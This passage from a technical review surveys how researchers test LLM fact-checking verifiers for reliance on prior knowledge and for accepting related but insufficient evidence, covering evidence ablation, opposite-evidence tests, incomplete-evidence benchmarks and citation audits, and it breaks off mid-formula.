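### Asking for a verdict without evidence

A verifier's accuracy from general knowledge alone is a baseline for its accuracy with evidence. In the experiment by Bernardelle and colleagues, for example, the evidence added only 20 points to Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on FEVEROUS, so the final score alone could overstate how much the model used the evidence.

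A model that answers "don't know" may still have relevant information in memory. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* compares 18 ways of judging a claim from the model alone. Methods that read the model's internal states, usually through a small trained classifier, generally did better than those based on its output probabilities, so a model's answer may not reflect everything it has stored about a claim.

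The baseline also can't show whether the model uses its memory when evidence is present. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this on an earlier generation of models in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They gave each model two short sentences about the same pair of names and asked whether the first entailed the second. Separately, they asked whether the second sentence was true, false or unknown.

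They then swapped the verb phrase in the first sentence for a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not, so answering "entailment" for the altered pair is false support. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were respectively 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to give this wrong answer when they had judged the second sentence true. A manual check found that 9.6% of the altered pairs were still entailments, so some of the answers counted as wrong were correct.

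McKenna and colleagues also found that the same three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to affirm a false entailment when the first sentence used rarer wording than the second. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, so relying on rarity often gives the right answer. A claim-only test would miss this bias because it depends on the wording of both sentences, not on remembering the claim.

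These models are long out of date, and they performed close to chance on the task until the prompt included four worked examples. The random-premise design is still useful because it gives the verifier a sentence that is about the people in the claim but doesn't establish the claim.

### Removing the cited evidence

Deng and colleagues turned evidence ablation into a repeated procedure, Fact-Ablated Evaluation. The verifier receives a claim and a set of sentences, and returns a verdict along with the sentences it cites as evidence. The program removes the cited sentences and runs the verifier again on the rest, repeating this for four rounds.

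Let a₀ be the accuracy with the full document and aᵣ the accuracy after r removals, always scored against the original label. The main measure is immediate sensitivity:

IS = 1 − a₁/a₀

If every verdict turns into an abstention after the first removal, a₁ is 0 and IS is 1, or 100%. End-state retention, ER = 1 − a₄/a₀, applies the same formula to the last round. Despite its name, a high ER means little accuracy remains. A third measure, ideal offset, is 1 minus the average accuracy over the four rounds.

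The table gives the results on FEVER. The last two columns restate IS and ER as the share of the original accuracy that survives.

| Verifier | Accuracy | IS | Kept after one removal | Kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 87.24 | 54.91 | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) | 80.78 | 75.15 | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B (2024) | 83.19 | 66.95 | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 83.08 | 43.79 | 56% | 32% |
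| Llama 3.1 8B, standard fine-tuning | 96.18 | 10.75 | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL training | 95.66 | 99.06 | 1% | 0% |

Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning starts at 83.08% accuracy. Its IS of 43.79 means that it keeps about 56% of that accuracy after the first removal of the sentences it cited, which brings it down to 46.7%. Standard fine-tuning on claims paired with their evidence raises the initial accuracy to 96.18%, which would make the model look like the better verifier on accuracy alone. But fine-tuning also lowers IS to 10.75, so the model keeps about 89% of its accuracy and still gets 85.8% of the claims right after the first removal.

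Deng and colleagues attribute the persistence largely to prior knowledge, but other sentences in the document may still support the claim. FEVER's annotators had to find sufficient evidence, not every supporting sentence. Queen's page, for example, could easily mention London twice. The procedure also removes only the sentences the verifier cites, and Llama's first citations covered only 69.4% of the annotated evidence sentences. A verifier that uses the evidence correctly but cites it poorly would therefore get a low IS. Deng and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

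The later rounds help to separate these explanations. If the verifier keeps its verdict because of leftover sentences, it should cite them next, the program should delete them, and accuracy should keep falling. Qwen and Gemini roughly followed this pattern, with Gemini keeping 25% of its accuracy after one removal and 2% after four. Leftover evidence may explain much of why their IS scores look low. Llama and GPT-4o-mini still kept 32% and 22% of their accuracy after four rounds, which is harder to explain by leftover evidence.

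Even that isn't conclusive, because verifiers sometimes cited no sentences or cited sentence numbers that didn't exist. The program then had nothing to delete, so the next round used the same packet, and accuracy could stay level for that reason alone.

Leftover evidence is a weaker explanation for why the fine-tuned model's accuracy hardly changed over the four rounds, because its first citations covered 85.1% of the annotated sentences. Deng and colleagues had excluded claims labelled "not enough information", so standard fine-tuning gave the model no examples of abstention, and it kept choosing between "supported" and "refuted" as it had learned to do.

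That explains why the verifier kept answering, but not why 85.8% of its answers were right, far more than guessing between two labels would give. The verifier still had some information about the correct label, which could have come from prior knowledge, leftover text, or the wording of the claim. The wording is a possible source because earlier work cited by McKenna and colleagues found that models trained on inference datasets can learn to predict labels from the hypothesis alone. The experiment shows convincingly that a verifier can be highly accurate while depending little on the cited evidence, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from memory.

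Combining the ablation with the claim-only test can help a developer work out why verdicts persist after evidence is removed. If they persist mainly on claims that the model already gets right from general knowledge, memory is the likely cause. If they persist just as often on claims it can't judge alone, the reduced packets may still contain relevant evidence, and someone should read a sample of them. Claims about invented people, or about events after the model's training, make a good control group because memory can hardly help with them.

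Results on other datasets also suggest that the subject makes a difference. On SciFact, which checks scientific claims against research abstracts, Llama 3.1 8B kept 52% of its accuracy after one removal but only 7% after four. A model is more likely to have memorized facts about famous bands than the findings of a particular paper. But abstracts are short, and after four removals there may be little left to cite.

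### Evidence from inside the model

Deng and colleagues also looked for prior knowledge in the model's internal activity. They ran the verifier in one condition with the document and an instruction to verify strictly against it, and in another with no document and an instruction to use general knowledge. For each condition, they selected the most active neurons that together produced 90% of the total activation. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%. They interpreted the neurons specific to the no-document condition as a sign of knowledge acquired in training.

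The two prompts differ in instructions and length, though, and either difference could activate other neurons. The comparison shows that the model processes the two prompts differently, but not that memory competes with the document when both are available.

Their second analysis uses the hidden state, a list of numbers that the model computes at the last token of the prompt, just before it answers. This state is h₀ with the full document, hᵣ after r removals, and h_K with no document and the general-knowledge instruction. They measured the cosine similarity between the changes hᵣ − h₀ and h_K − h₀. A value near 1 would mean that removing evidence moves the hidden state almost directly towards h_K.

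As evidence was removed, the similarity rose for the untrained verifier, from 0.427 to 0.456 on SciFact. After REAL training, it stayed near 0.430. By the second removal, the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped on FEVER or on Check-COVID, a set of claims about COVID-19, but they did overlap on Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims.

Deleting sentences makes the prompt more like one with no document, which should cause some movement in this direction whatever the model relies on. The REAL comparison partly controls for that. However, the model's state just before it answers also reflects the answer it is about to give. The untrained model often goes on to write "supported" or "refuted", as it would under the general-knowledge instruction, while the REAL model abstains. The measure may therefore largely repeat information already in the verdicts. A fairer comparison would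 use the same instruction in both conditions and replace the missing document with an unrelated one of equal length.

### Replacing the evidence with its opposite

Replacing the evidence with opposite evidence is a sharper test than removing it, because the verifier's memory and the evidence then support different verdicts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, ran a simple version of this test on models that grade answers. The grader receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate agrees with the reference. They replaced the correct reference with a wrong one, either a random name or term of the same type or a plausible alternative, and wrote one candidate to match each reference.

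Half the candidates agree with the reference in each condition, so a grader that rejected everything would score 50%. One that ignored a swapped reference and graded from memory would score close to zero. The table gives accuracy with random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Grader | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 98.5 | 49.8 |
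| Qwen3 30B (2025) | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version (2025) | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 97.6 | 95.3 |

The graders typically erred by rejecting a candidate that plainly matched the swapped reference. When Lee and colleagues instead swapped in the grader's own mistaken answer, accuracy barely fell. The graders could therefore compare two answers, but failed when the reference contradicted their prior knowledge. This is stronger evidence that prior knowledge influences verdicts than a verdict that stays the same after evidence is removed, because here no remaining sentence supports the answer the grader already held.

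Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not remove the weakness. Their comparisons of model sizes support that, but GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 lost far less than the ordinary one. The task is also easier than fact-checking, since the reference is a bare answer rather than a page of prose. Random swaps can also be absurd, such as one that gives Joyce John II, who never played football, as the answer to a question about the best goalkeeper. With plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o fell only to 77.1%.

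Sun and colleagues tested opposite evidence in fact-checking, using a method called PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation). They first asked each model for a verdict on each claim ten times without evidence. If all ten verdicts agreed, they counted the model as confident about that claim, and otherwise as uncertain. They then divided the confident and uncertain cases by whether the verdict was right, which gave four states of prior belief.

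They then supplied evidence that pointed the other way. Where the claim-only verdict was wrong, the model received the real evidence, and the correction rate (CR) is the share of these verdicts that became right. Where it was right, the model received false evidence written with GPT-4o, and the persistence rate (PR) is the share that stayed right. The margin combines the two:

margin = CR + PR − 1

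The margin is positive if real evidence corrects the model more often than false evidence misleads it. The rates in the table come from the published totals and pool confident and uncertain claims. The published margin is the sum of one margin for confident claims and one for uncertain claims, so it can range from −2 to +2. It weights the two groups equally, although only about 7% of DeepSeek-v3's claims were uncertain. The last column instead applies the formula once to the pooled rates.

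| Verifier | Right without evidence | Persistence | Correction | Published margin | Pooled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 64.2% | 70.2% | 43.5% | +0.235 | +0.137 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 55.0% | 52.2% | +0.085 | +0.072 |
| Phi-4 | 42.3% | 49.2% | 53.3% | −0.004 | +0.024 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.7% | 51.0% | 31.8% | −0.115 | −0.172 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.7% | 61.6% | 27.3% | −0.190 | −0.111 |
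| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 39.8% | 27.0% | −0.521 | −0.331 |
| Llama3 8B | 61.3% | 30.7% | 33.7% | −0.661 | −0.356 |

Qwen3 32B was by far the most accurate model without evidence, yet false evidence overturned about half of its correct verdicts. High accuracy without evidence is therefore a poor guide to how a verifier handles evidence that contradicts what it believes. Qwen3's persistence on confident claims had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so its exact place in the ranking is uncertain. Mistral's accuracy of 14.7% is far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two labels, which suggests a problem with how the model answered the prompt more than mistaken beliefs.

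The margin is of little use for choosing an attribution verifier, because it is zero both for a model that always follows the evidence and for one that ignores it completely. The model that always follows the evidence would have a correction rate of 100% and a persistence rate of zero. The margin measures whether a model can tell true evidence from false, which matters for a truth-checker, but in an attribution verifier high persistence is the fault to look for.

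The prompt told the models to judge "based on the provided information and your internal knowledge" and to answer only "support" or "refute". It therefore allowed them to override the evidence and gave them no way to abstain if they judged the evidence inadequate. This means the results also don't measure how often a model ignores an instruction to use only the evidence. To test an evidence-only verifier, a developer would have to rerun the procedure with the verifier's own instructions and every verdict it can return.

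Llama3 8B followed false evidence on about 69% of the claims it had first judged correctly, but followed real evidence on only 34% of those it had first judged incorrectly. A general preference for memory over evidence would not produce this difference, but the quality of the evidence might. GPT-4o wrote some of the false evidence specifically to refute or support the claim, while the real evidence includes fragments of web text that sometimes barely address it.

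The false evidence has flaws too. Three annotators checked 100 items and judged that 88% were misleading in the intended way. One method replaces names and dates in the real evidence, which can change the subject instead of contradicting the claim. In a published example, the claim concerns American airstrikes in Yemen in April 2025, and the altered evidence describes a campaign in Oman in March 2026. Both could be true, so a verifier that keeps its verdict has not resisted a contradiction. This may partly explain why most models kept their verdicts more often when names were swapped than when the evidence was rewritten as a whole.

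The margin also depends heavily on the test set. Llama3 8B scored −0.661 in the main test but −0.007 on PUBHEALTH, a set of health claims with additional labels such as "unproven". It corrected 73.6% of its confident errors on PUBHEALTH, compared with 30.8% in the main test.

Sun and colleagues also tested models with evidence about events after their training. All the claims in this part were true, and the researchers kept only those the model had rejected without evidence. When given the evidence, Llama3 8B accepted 97% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 26%. The researchers conclude that models tend to take in new facts more readily than they revise wrong beliefs. But a model that answered "support" whenever it was given any evidence would score 100%, so the test needs false claims about new events to show which models follow the evidence. The Gemini result is still worrying,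 because a fact-checker that rejects three quarters of true, documented claims about recent events would be of little use for news.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the verifier to use only the evidence. A stricter prompt in the study by Seo and colleagues made o1 and o3-mini accept far fewer claims that needed outside facts, but such instructions don't solve the problem. The prompt that Deng and colleagues show for their evidence condition already tells the verifier to check the claim strictly against the evidence, and Llama 3.1 8B still kept 56% of its accuracy after the first removal. Lee and colleagues tried detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and report that the failure persisted with all three. On their figures, switching to a newer model or a reasoning version helps more than rewriting the prompt.

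McKenna and colleagues concluded that models use names to recall what they have memorised, so masking names should make it harder for a verifier to rely on memory. In one control, they replaced "India exports tons of rice" with "location X exports tons of food Y", which leaves the logic intact. A developer testing a verifier could do the same throughout the claim and the retrieved evidence, using the same label each time a person or place appears.

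Names are harder to mask in real evidence packets than in two short sentences. A description of a rock band with a hit called "Bohemian Rhapsody" still identifies Queen when the name is masked. Masking also removes knowledge that a careful reader needs, such as that Iraq is in the Middle East. It is probably more useful as a diagnostic. If a verdict changes when the names are masked, a person can check whether the verifier had relied on a remembered fact or on a legitimate clue.

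*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) takes a different approach to the bias that McKenna and colleagues found, controlling the premise so that the model always regards it as true. If a true premise entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis should also be true, so what the model remembers about whether the hypothesis is true becomes a useful signal of entailment. The method improved two models' performance on sentence pairs of the kind McKenna and colleagues used. It suits general questions, such as whether governing a state makes someone a politician, better than fact-checking, where the question is what one particular passage establishes.

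REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), the method of Deng and colleagues, changes the model itself. Each training claim c appears twice. With the full set of sentences S, the target is the correct label l* and its evidence E*. With the evidence removed, leaving the reduced set S′, the target is "not enough information" (NEI) and no citation. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

L = −log P(l*, E* | c, S) − log P(NEI, ∅ | c, S′)

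The second term penalises the model for keeping its verdict after the evidence is removed. If S′ still contained supporting sentences, the model would be penalised for a verdict that the text justified. Deng and colleagues therefore had three other models search each document for further evidence, and added to the evidence any sentence that a majority chose.

Although training used only FEVER, the effect carried over to the other datasets, where IS ranged from 92.19 to 95.58. Training Qwen2.5 7B the same way raised its IS on FEVER from 59.95 to 99.04. Direct switches between "supported" and "refuted" were rare, so most of the accuracy lost after each removal came from abstentions, as intended.

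Deng and colleagues say that the improvement does not reduce fact-checking performance. This is true on most datasets when REAL is compared with the untrained models, but less so when it is compared with standard fine-tuning. On Climate-FEVER, REAL scored 74.86% and standard fine-tuning scored 84.45%. The two were within one point of each other on FEVER and SciFact, and REAL was one point ahead on Check-COVID.

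Comparison with a version trained with the added evidence sentences but without the ablated examples better isolates the effect of the ablated examples. That version scored 84.79% on Climate-FEVER, so adding the ablated examples lowered the score by about ten points. The score on the stricter measure, which requires a correct label and at least one correct citation, also fell from 74.86% to 68.69%.

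This may not all be a loss. The model with standard fine-tuning kept 96% of its Climate-FEVER accuracy after the first removal, so many of its correct labels may have depended little on the evidence. Abstaining on some of those claims could be the right attribution verdict. However, Climate-FEVER consists of isolated sentences from several articles, whereas FEVER uses continuous documents, and the REAL model may have become too reluctant to combine separate sentences. Telling these explanations apart would require reading the claims on which the two models differ.

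A model trained with REAL could also learn to check whether the document contains a relevant sentence and then answer from memory. REAL's own scores would not reveal this, because the model would still abstain every time the evidence was removed. The training doesn't penalise it either, because the evidence in FEVER nearly always agrees with the facts. Deng and colleagues did not test REAL with opposite evidence. Adding a third version of each training claim, with contradicting evidence and the opposite label, might stop a model from answering from memory, and the opposite-evidence test would show whether it did.

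The last remedy chooses between the verifier's verdicts with and without evidence, and doesn't change the model itself. Sun and colleagues sample the verifier five times without the evidence and five times with it, recording the probability it assigns to the claim being true. For each set, they calculate a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is low when the five runs agree. If the divergence with evidence exceeds the divergence without it by a set threshold (between 0.06 and 0.08), the system returns the verdict reached without evidence. Otherwise, it returns the verdict reached with evidence.

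This method had the best overall accuracy on four of the six models tested and the second best on the other two. The scores were modest, from 57% to 63% on a mixture of true and false evidence with two possible verdicts. On GPT-4o-mini, it scored only 0.14 points higher than a simple prompt to judge whether the evidence is correct, though it used ten model calls per claim.

The arbitration method also works against attribution, as one of the paper's own cases shows. The claim is that students arrested on campus are twice as likely not to graduate, and that those who have appeared in court are even less likely to graduate. The evidence is mainly that dropouts are three and a half times as likely as graduates to be arrested, which is a different statistic. The model consistently supported the claim from memory, but its probabilities varied widely once it saw the evidence, so the method returned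 "support". This was false support, because an attribution verifier should have abstained.

The claim-only runs can still serve to flag conflicts for review, as long as they don't change the verdict.

A developer who needs an attribution verifier can reasonably start with a recent reasoning model, a strict instruction and a set of opposite-evidence claims. Paired training makes sense only if the verifier still fails and its weights can be fine-tuned. The newest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5, from August 2025. No results from these tests appear to have been published for models released in the second half of 2026, so a team that uses one has to run the tests itself.

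## Related passages accepted as support, and good evidence rejected

Even a verifier that sets aside its prior knowledge can wrongly judge a claim supported, because it may mistake a passage on the same topic for one that establishes the claim. For example, people who claimed that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 cited a 2005 laboratory study in which chloroquine sharply reduced infection with a SARS coronavirus. The study shares the claim's topic and much of its wording, but the researchers tested a different drug on an earlier virus in cell cultures, so their results can be correct without showing that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19.

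The table shows common gaps between a claim and a related passage. The migraine and coffee examples are invented.

| Gap | Claim | Related passage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | Hydroxychloroquine reduces infection in cell cultures. | Chloroquine reduced infection in cell cultures. | Evidence about the drug in the claim |
| Missing premise | Chloroquine protects patients. | Chloroquine reduced infection in cell cultures. | A reason to think that patients respond as the cells did |
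| Evidence for a weaker claim | The drug cures migraine. | The drug shortens migraine attacks. | Evidence that the attacks stop |
| Correlation read as cause | Coffee prevents strokes. | Coffee drinkers have fewer strokes. | Evidence that nothing else about coffee drinkers explains the difference |
| One part of a compound claim | Christopher Nolan directed a 2006 film in which Ron Perkins plays a hotel manager. | Nolan directed *The Prestige* (2006). | The cast |

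Another search could easily find the cast of *The Prestige*, but more cell-culture studies would not show what happens in patients. A pipeline that responds to every gap by retrieving more of the same kind of evidence will therefore leave some gaps unfilled.

### False claims that cite real research

The chloroquine case comes from *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected health claims that professional fact-checkers had rejected for misrepresenting a study, and paired each claim with passages from that study. Classifiers trained on scientific fact-checking data scored between 82% and 91% on their own test sets, but they labeled 37% to 56% of 84 misrepresenting claims as "supported".

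Part of this failure comes from how the verdicts were combined. Each claim came with about six passages, and a single "supported" verdict decided the result unless another passage produced a "refuted" verdict, no matter how many produced "not enough information". A pipeline that judges passages one by one and accepts a claim if any passage is judged to support it has the same weakness.

Glockner and colleagues also asked language models about the claims with and without the passages. GPT-4 (2023) accepted 3.6% of the false claims without the passages and 27.4% with them. GPT-3.5 went from 1.6% to 38.9%. On true claims from two other datasets, the evidence raised GPT-4's acceptance only from 49.7% to 55.0%. Prior knowledge had helped the models reject the false claims. A verifier that must judge only the evidence can't use that knowledge, so it has to recognize from the text alone that the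 passages don't support the claim.

### Incomplete evidence

Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGROUND*, tested missing premises more systematically. They took 1,625 claims from four datasets. EntailmentBank contains school science, and WiCE pairs statements from Wikipedia with web evidence. HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain questions that require several facts, which a language model rewrote as statements. Each claim was tested with four kinds of evidence packet:

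- Complete: all the annotated evidence.
- Redundant: the same evidence plus unrelated or distracting sentences.
- Incomplete: a random part of the annotated evidence.
- Uninformative: a random selection that lacks at least one annotated sentence and includes at least one distractor.

The verifier had to answer "entailment" for the first two and "not entailment" for the others. Unlike evidence ablation, this test removes sentences regardless of which ones the verifier cites.

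On EntailmentBank, GPT-4o correctly judged 97.4% of the complete packets but only 34.4% of the incomplete ones. A small NLI model, meaning a classifier trained on natural language inference, correctly judged 83.5% of the incomplete packets. The table shows the percentage of complete packets, then incomplete packets, that each verifier accepted, so a perfect verifier would score 100 / 0.

| Verifier | EntailmentBank | WiCE | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
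|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 97.4 / 65.6 | 68.4 / 14.7 | 82.2 / 25.2 | 48.0 / 15.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 85.3 / 32.1 | 44.2 / 2.8 | 67.0 / 5.0 | 31.4 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 95.9 / 81.2 | 87.4 / 71.6 | 82.8 / 45.0 | 40.0 / 16.0 |
| NLI-xxlarge (DeBERTa, 2021) | 76.8 / 16.5 | 45.6 / 2.5 | 82.2 / 6.8 | 43.6 / 2.0 |

Redundant sentences made little difference to GPT-4o, whose accuracy stayed within five points of its score on complete packets.

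Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models fill gaps in the evidence from internal knowledge. That is plausible, especially for school science, but some of the labels are disputable. One claim is that the northern hemisphere will have the most sunlight in summer. Its complete evidence has three premises:

- The northern hemisphere is a kind of hemisphere of earth.
- If a place is in summer, it will have the most sunlight.
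- A hemisphere of earth is a kind of place.

If the random draw drops only the third premise, the benchmark still labels the example "not entailment", even though almost every reader already knows that a hemisphere is a place. If the draw keeps only the first premise, the remaining evidence doesn't mention sunlight or summer, and accepting the claim is clearly an error. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet made that error. GPT-4o's 65.6% includes both kinds of case in unknown proportions.

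GPT-4o accepted 45.6% of the uninformative packets on EntailmentBank. Missing truisms alone are unlikely to explain that rate, but some of these packets may also contain most of the premises, so this is only a partial check. A better test would remove one premise at a time and ask people whether an ordinary reader would supply it.

All the claims are also true, so a model could accept them from memory, which a claim-only test would help to detect.

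### Newer models

The language models in this experiment date from 2024, but newer ones also return a verdict when the evidence is inadequate. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models claims from AVeriTeC with the annotators' evidence and let them answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information".

Annotators had judged the evidence insufficient for 35 of the claims. GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) still answered "supports" or "refutes" on 8.6% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) and Mistral Small 4 (March 2026) on 20%, and gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) on 28.6%. On 50 similar claims from VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia edits, the four models did so on 38% to 48%.

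These figures include wrong refutations, so the rate of false support is probably lower. The samples are also small, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Terra on AVeriTeC runs from 3% to 22%. Xu turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, so the models may do better in ordinary use. Still, the problem persists in models released after 2024. No comparable test appears to exist for verifiers released later in 2026.

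Xu mainly studies evidence that points both ways. For example, the evidence on whether face masks cause hypoxia refutes the claim for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, even though "conflicting" was an available verdict. The four newer models gave one-sided verdicts on between 21.3% and 48.0% of 150 claims labeled "conflicting". Nobody has independently confirmed these labels, so the rates measure disagreement with AVeriTeC's annotators.

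Xu's original prompt explained when to answer "conflicting" and gave three worked examples. When Xu replaced it with one that only named the four verdicts, the one-sided rate rose to 59–64%. A label for partial or mixed support therefore needs a definition and examples before a team can expect a verifier to use it.

### Good evidence rejected

A verifier can avoid nearly all false support by rejecting most packets, including many complete ones, but each complete packet it rejects is a false rejection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only 2.8% of the incomplete WiCE packets, but it also accepted only 44.2% of the complete ones. Whether GPT-4o or the NLI model is more accurate depends on the dataset. If complete and incomplete packets are equally common, GPT-4o is right on 66% of EntailmentBank packets and the NLI model on 80%. On WiCE, GPT-4o is right on 77% and the NLI model on 72%.

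Pavlíček and colleagues cite Joren and colleagues, who found a similar pattern in question answering. Small models often abstained or erred even when the evidence was sufficient, while large models tended to answer without enough evidence. A larger verifier may therefore reject good evidence less often but accept insufficient evidence more often.

Some apparent false rejections are caused by labeling errors in the benchmark. One MuSiQue claim is that the maker of the Acura Legend, the manufacturer of the Scion xB, and Nissan opened US assembly plants in 1981. The evidence names Honda and Toyota as the makers of the two cars. It then describes Honda, Toyota and Nissan as "affected by the 1981 voluntary export restraints" and reports that they opened US plants. But 1981 is the year of the restraints, and the same sentence places the openings a decade after the 1973 oil crisis. A verifier is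 therefore right to reject this packet, even though the benchmark labels it complete. Similar errors may help explain why every verifier in the table did so badly on complete MuSiQue packets, but confirming this would require a review of the labels.

*Peerify* tests false rejection more cleanly. One of its test sets has 500 claims taken directly from scientific manuscripts, so "supported" is always the right answer. The researchers read 150 errors on this set, 30 from each of five verifiers, including o4-mini and GPT-5-mini (both 2025). In 83 cases, the verifier had the right passage but did not label the claim "supported" because the passage did not repeat some detail word for word, such as an exact count or a pointer to an appendix. Another 54 errors came from searches that missed the passage, and 13 from replies that a program could not parse.

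GPT-5-mini, for instance, would not confirm a claim that quoted an exact image-segmentation score of 44.91%. It also rated a claim about several compression techniques tested in five settings as only partially supported, because it judged the list incomplete. A careful verifier should check such details but should not require them to appear in a particular form. Even the strict standard allows paraphrase and arithmetic, so stating that standard explicitly in the prompt might remove some of these errors.

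How often each verifier rejects good evidence also depends on the passages it receives. With ten retrieved passages, o4-mini accepted 90.4% of the supported claims and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) accepted 84.4%. When the team supplied only the paragraph supporting each claim, o4-mini accepted 98.8%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 86.0%. Better retrieval and fewer passages would therefore fix most of o4-mini's false rejections, while Claude Haiku 4.5 probably needs different instructions.

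A verifier that accepts too much also scores well on a test made up only of supported claims. Qwen2.5 7B (2024) accepted 85.2% of these claims, slightly more than GPT-5-mini's 83.1%. But when the models judged review claims with a mixture of labels against the whole manuscript, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy was 17.0%, compared with 37.9% for GPT-5-mini.

The caution of small NLI models also looks less useful here. Three of them accepted 7% to 51% of supported claims, depending on the model and search method. They take at most 512 tokens, so the decisive sentence often fell outside their input. This makes them poor substitutes for a language model on long packets, regardless of their results on EntailmentBank's short premises.

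### What citation audits find

A team that checks AI-written reports will often find cited sources that are related to a claim but don't adequately support it. The usual measure of support is citation accuracy, which *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines as the share of citations whose source supports the accompanying statement. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured relevance and support separately for 14 models that search the web and write reports with citations. GPT-5.4 (2026) cited relevant pages 93.7% of the time, but the pages supported its statements only 47.7% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), scored 95.7% for relevance and 76.8% for support.

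More searching widened the gap between relevance and support. The share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported the text fell from 78.6% when it could make up to two tool calls to 16.7% when it could make up to 150, while relevance stayed at or above 95% at every limit tested. Claude Opus 4.6's (2026) support rate fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload. Their scoring may also contribute, because it applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including any it wasn't intended to cover.

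Many citations support only part of the statement they are attached to. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real biomedical sources, written by GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. A judge model rated 37.4% as supporting the statement, 46.7% as supporting part of it and 15.9% as pointing to the wrong paper. A second judge put the wrong-paper share at 10.6%. Judge models have the same difficulty as other verifiers, so these percentages combine the writers' mistakes with the judges'.

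Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, examined partial support more closely. They asked 14 models to answer 222 synthetic clinical questions and to back every claim with an exact quotation from a medical guideline. A program checked that the quotations were genuine. A language model, which did not see the rest of the guideline, then judged whether they supported the claims.

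Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%, or 97.7% if partial support counts. GPT-5.4 scored 75.6% for full support and 98.3% with partial support included. The two models look almost equal when partial support counts, despite the large gap in full support, so an audit that merges "partial" with "supported" can miss most of the claims that lack full support.

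Claude Opus 5's own quotations fully supported 37.1% of its claims, but when Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, they found full support for 85.1%. For nearly half of the claims, the support was in the material and the model had quoted too little of it. These results include models from the second half of 2026, but those models wrote the claims and did not verify them.

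### Checking a claim part by part

Several of these errors come from judging the claim as a whole. A verifier can work through it in four steps instead:

1. List the parts of the claim, keeping every name, date, quantity and condition. Treat a causal word such as "prevents" as a part of its own.
2. For each part, copy the exact words in the packet that establish it, and have a program confirm that they are there.
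3. If the words fall short, write down the premise that would close the gap.
4. Decide whether the written definition of support allows that premise. If it doesn't, return "not enough information", or "refuted" if the packet contradicts the part.

Applied to the MuSiQue claim, the steps give this result:

| Part of the claim | Words in the packet | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| Honda makes the Acura Legend | "manufactured by Honda" | None |
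| Toyota makes the Scion xB | "made by Toyota" | None |
| Honda, Toyota and Nissan opened US plants | "opened US assembly plants" | None |
| They did so in 1981 | "the 1981 voluntary export restraints" | The plants opened in the year of the restraints |

The last premise is a specific fact about these companies rather than common knowledge, so the verdict is "not enough information". For the hemisphere claim, the missing premise would be that a hemisphere is a place, which a permissive standard would allow.

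The instructions can also distinguish relevance from support. The prompt in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on medical evidence, reserves "supports" for passages that state or entail the complete claim and labels those that only concern the claim "insufficient". It also forbids the verifier to weaken, strengthen or reinterpret the claim. A verifier that changes the claim can accept a passage about shorter migraine attacks as support for a cure.

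No published experiment appears to test all four steps together, but several test parts of them. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o use a checklist to assess whether the evidence was relevant, complete and free of repetition before giving a verdict. The table compares both error rates under the basic prompt and the checklist.

| Dataset | False support on incomplete packets | False rejection of complete packets |
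|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 65.6% → 37.1% | 2.6% → 11.8% |
| WiCE | 14.7% → 3.2% | 31.6% → 50.2% |
| HotpotQA | 25.2% → 12.6% | 17.8% → 20.6% |
| MuSiQue | 15.8% → 9.2% | 52.0% → 55.4% |

False support fell on every dataset and false rejection rose on every one. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common adequate evidence is and how much each error costs. Let p be the share of packets that establish their claim, and c the cost of one false support relative to one false rejection. If false support falls by S points and false rejection rises by R points, the checklist pays when

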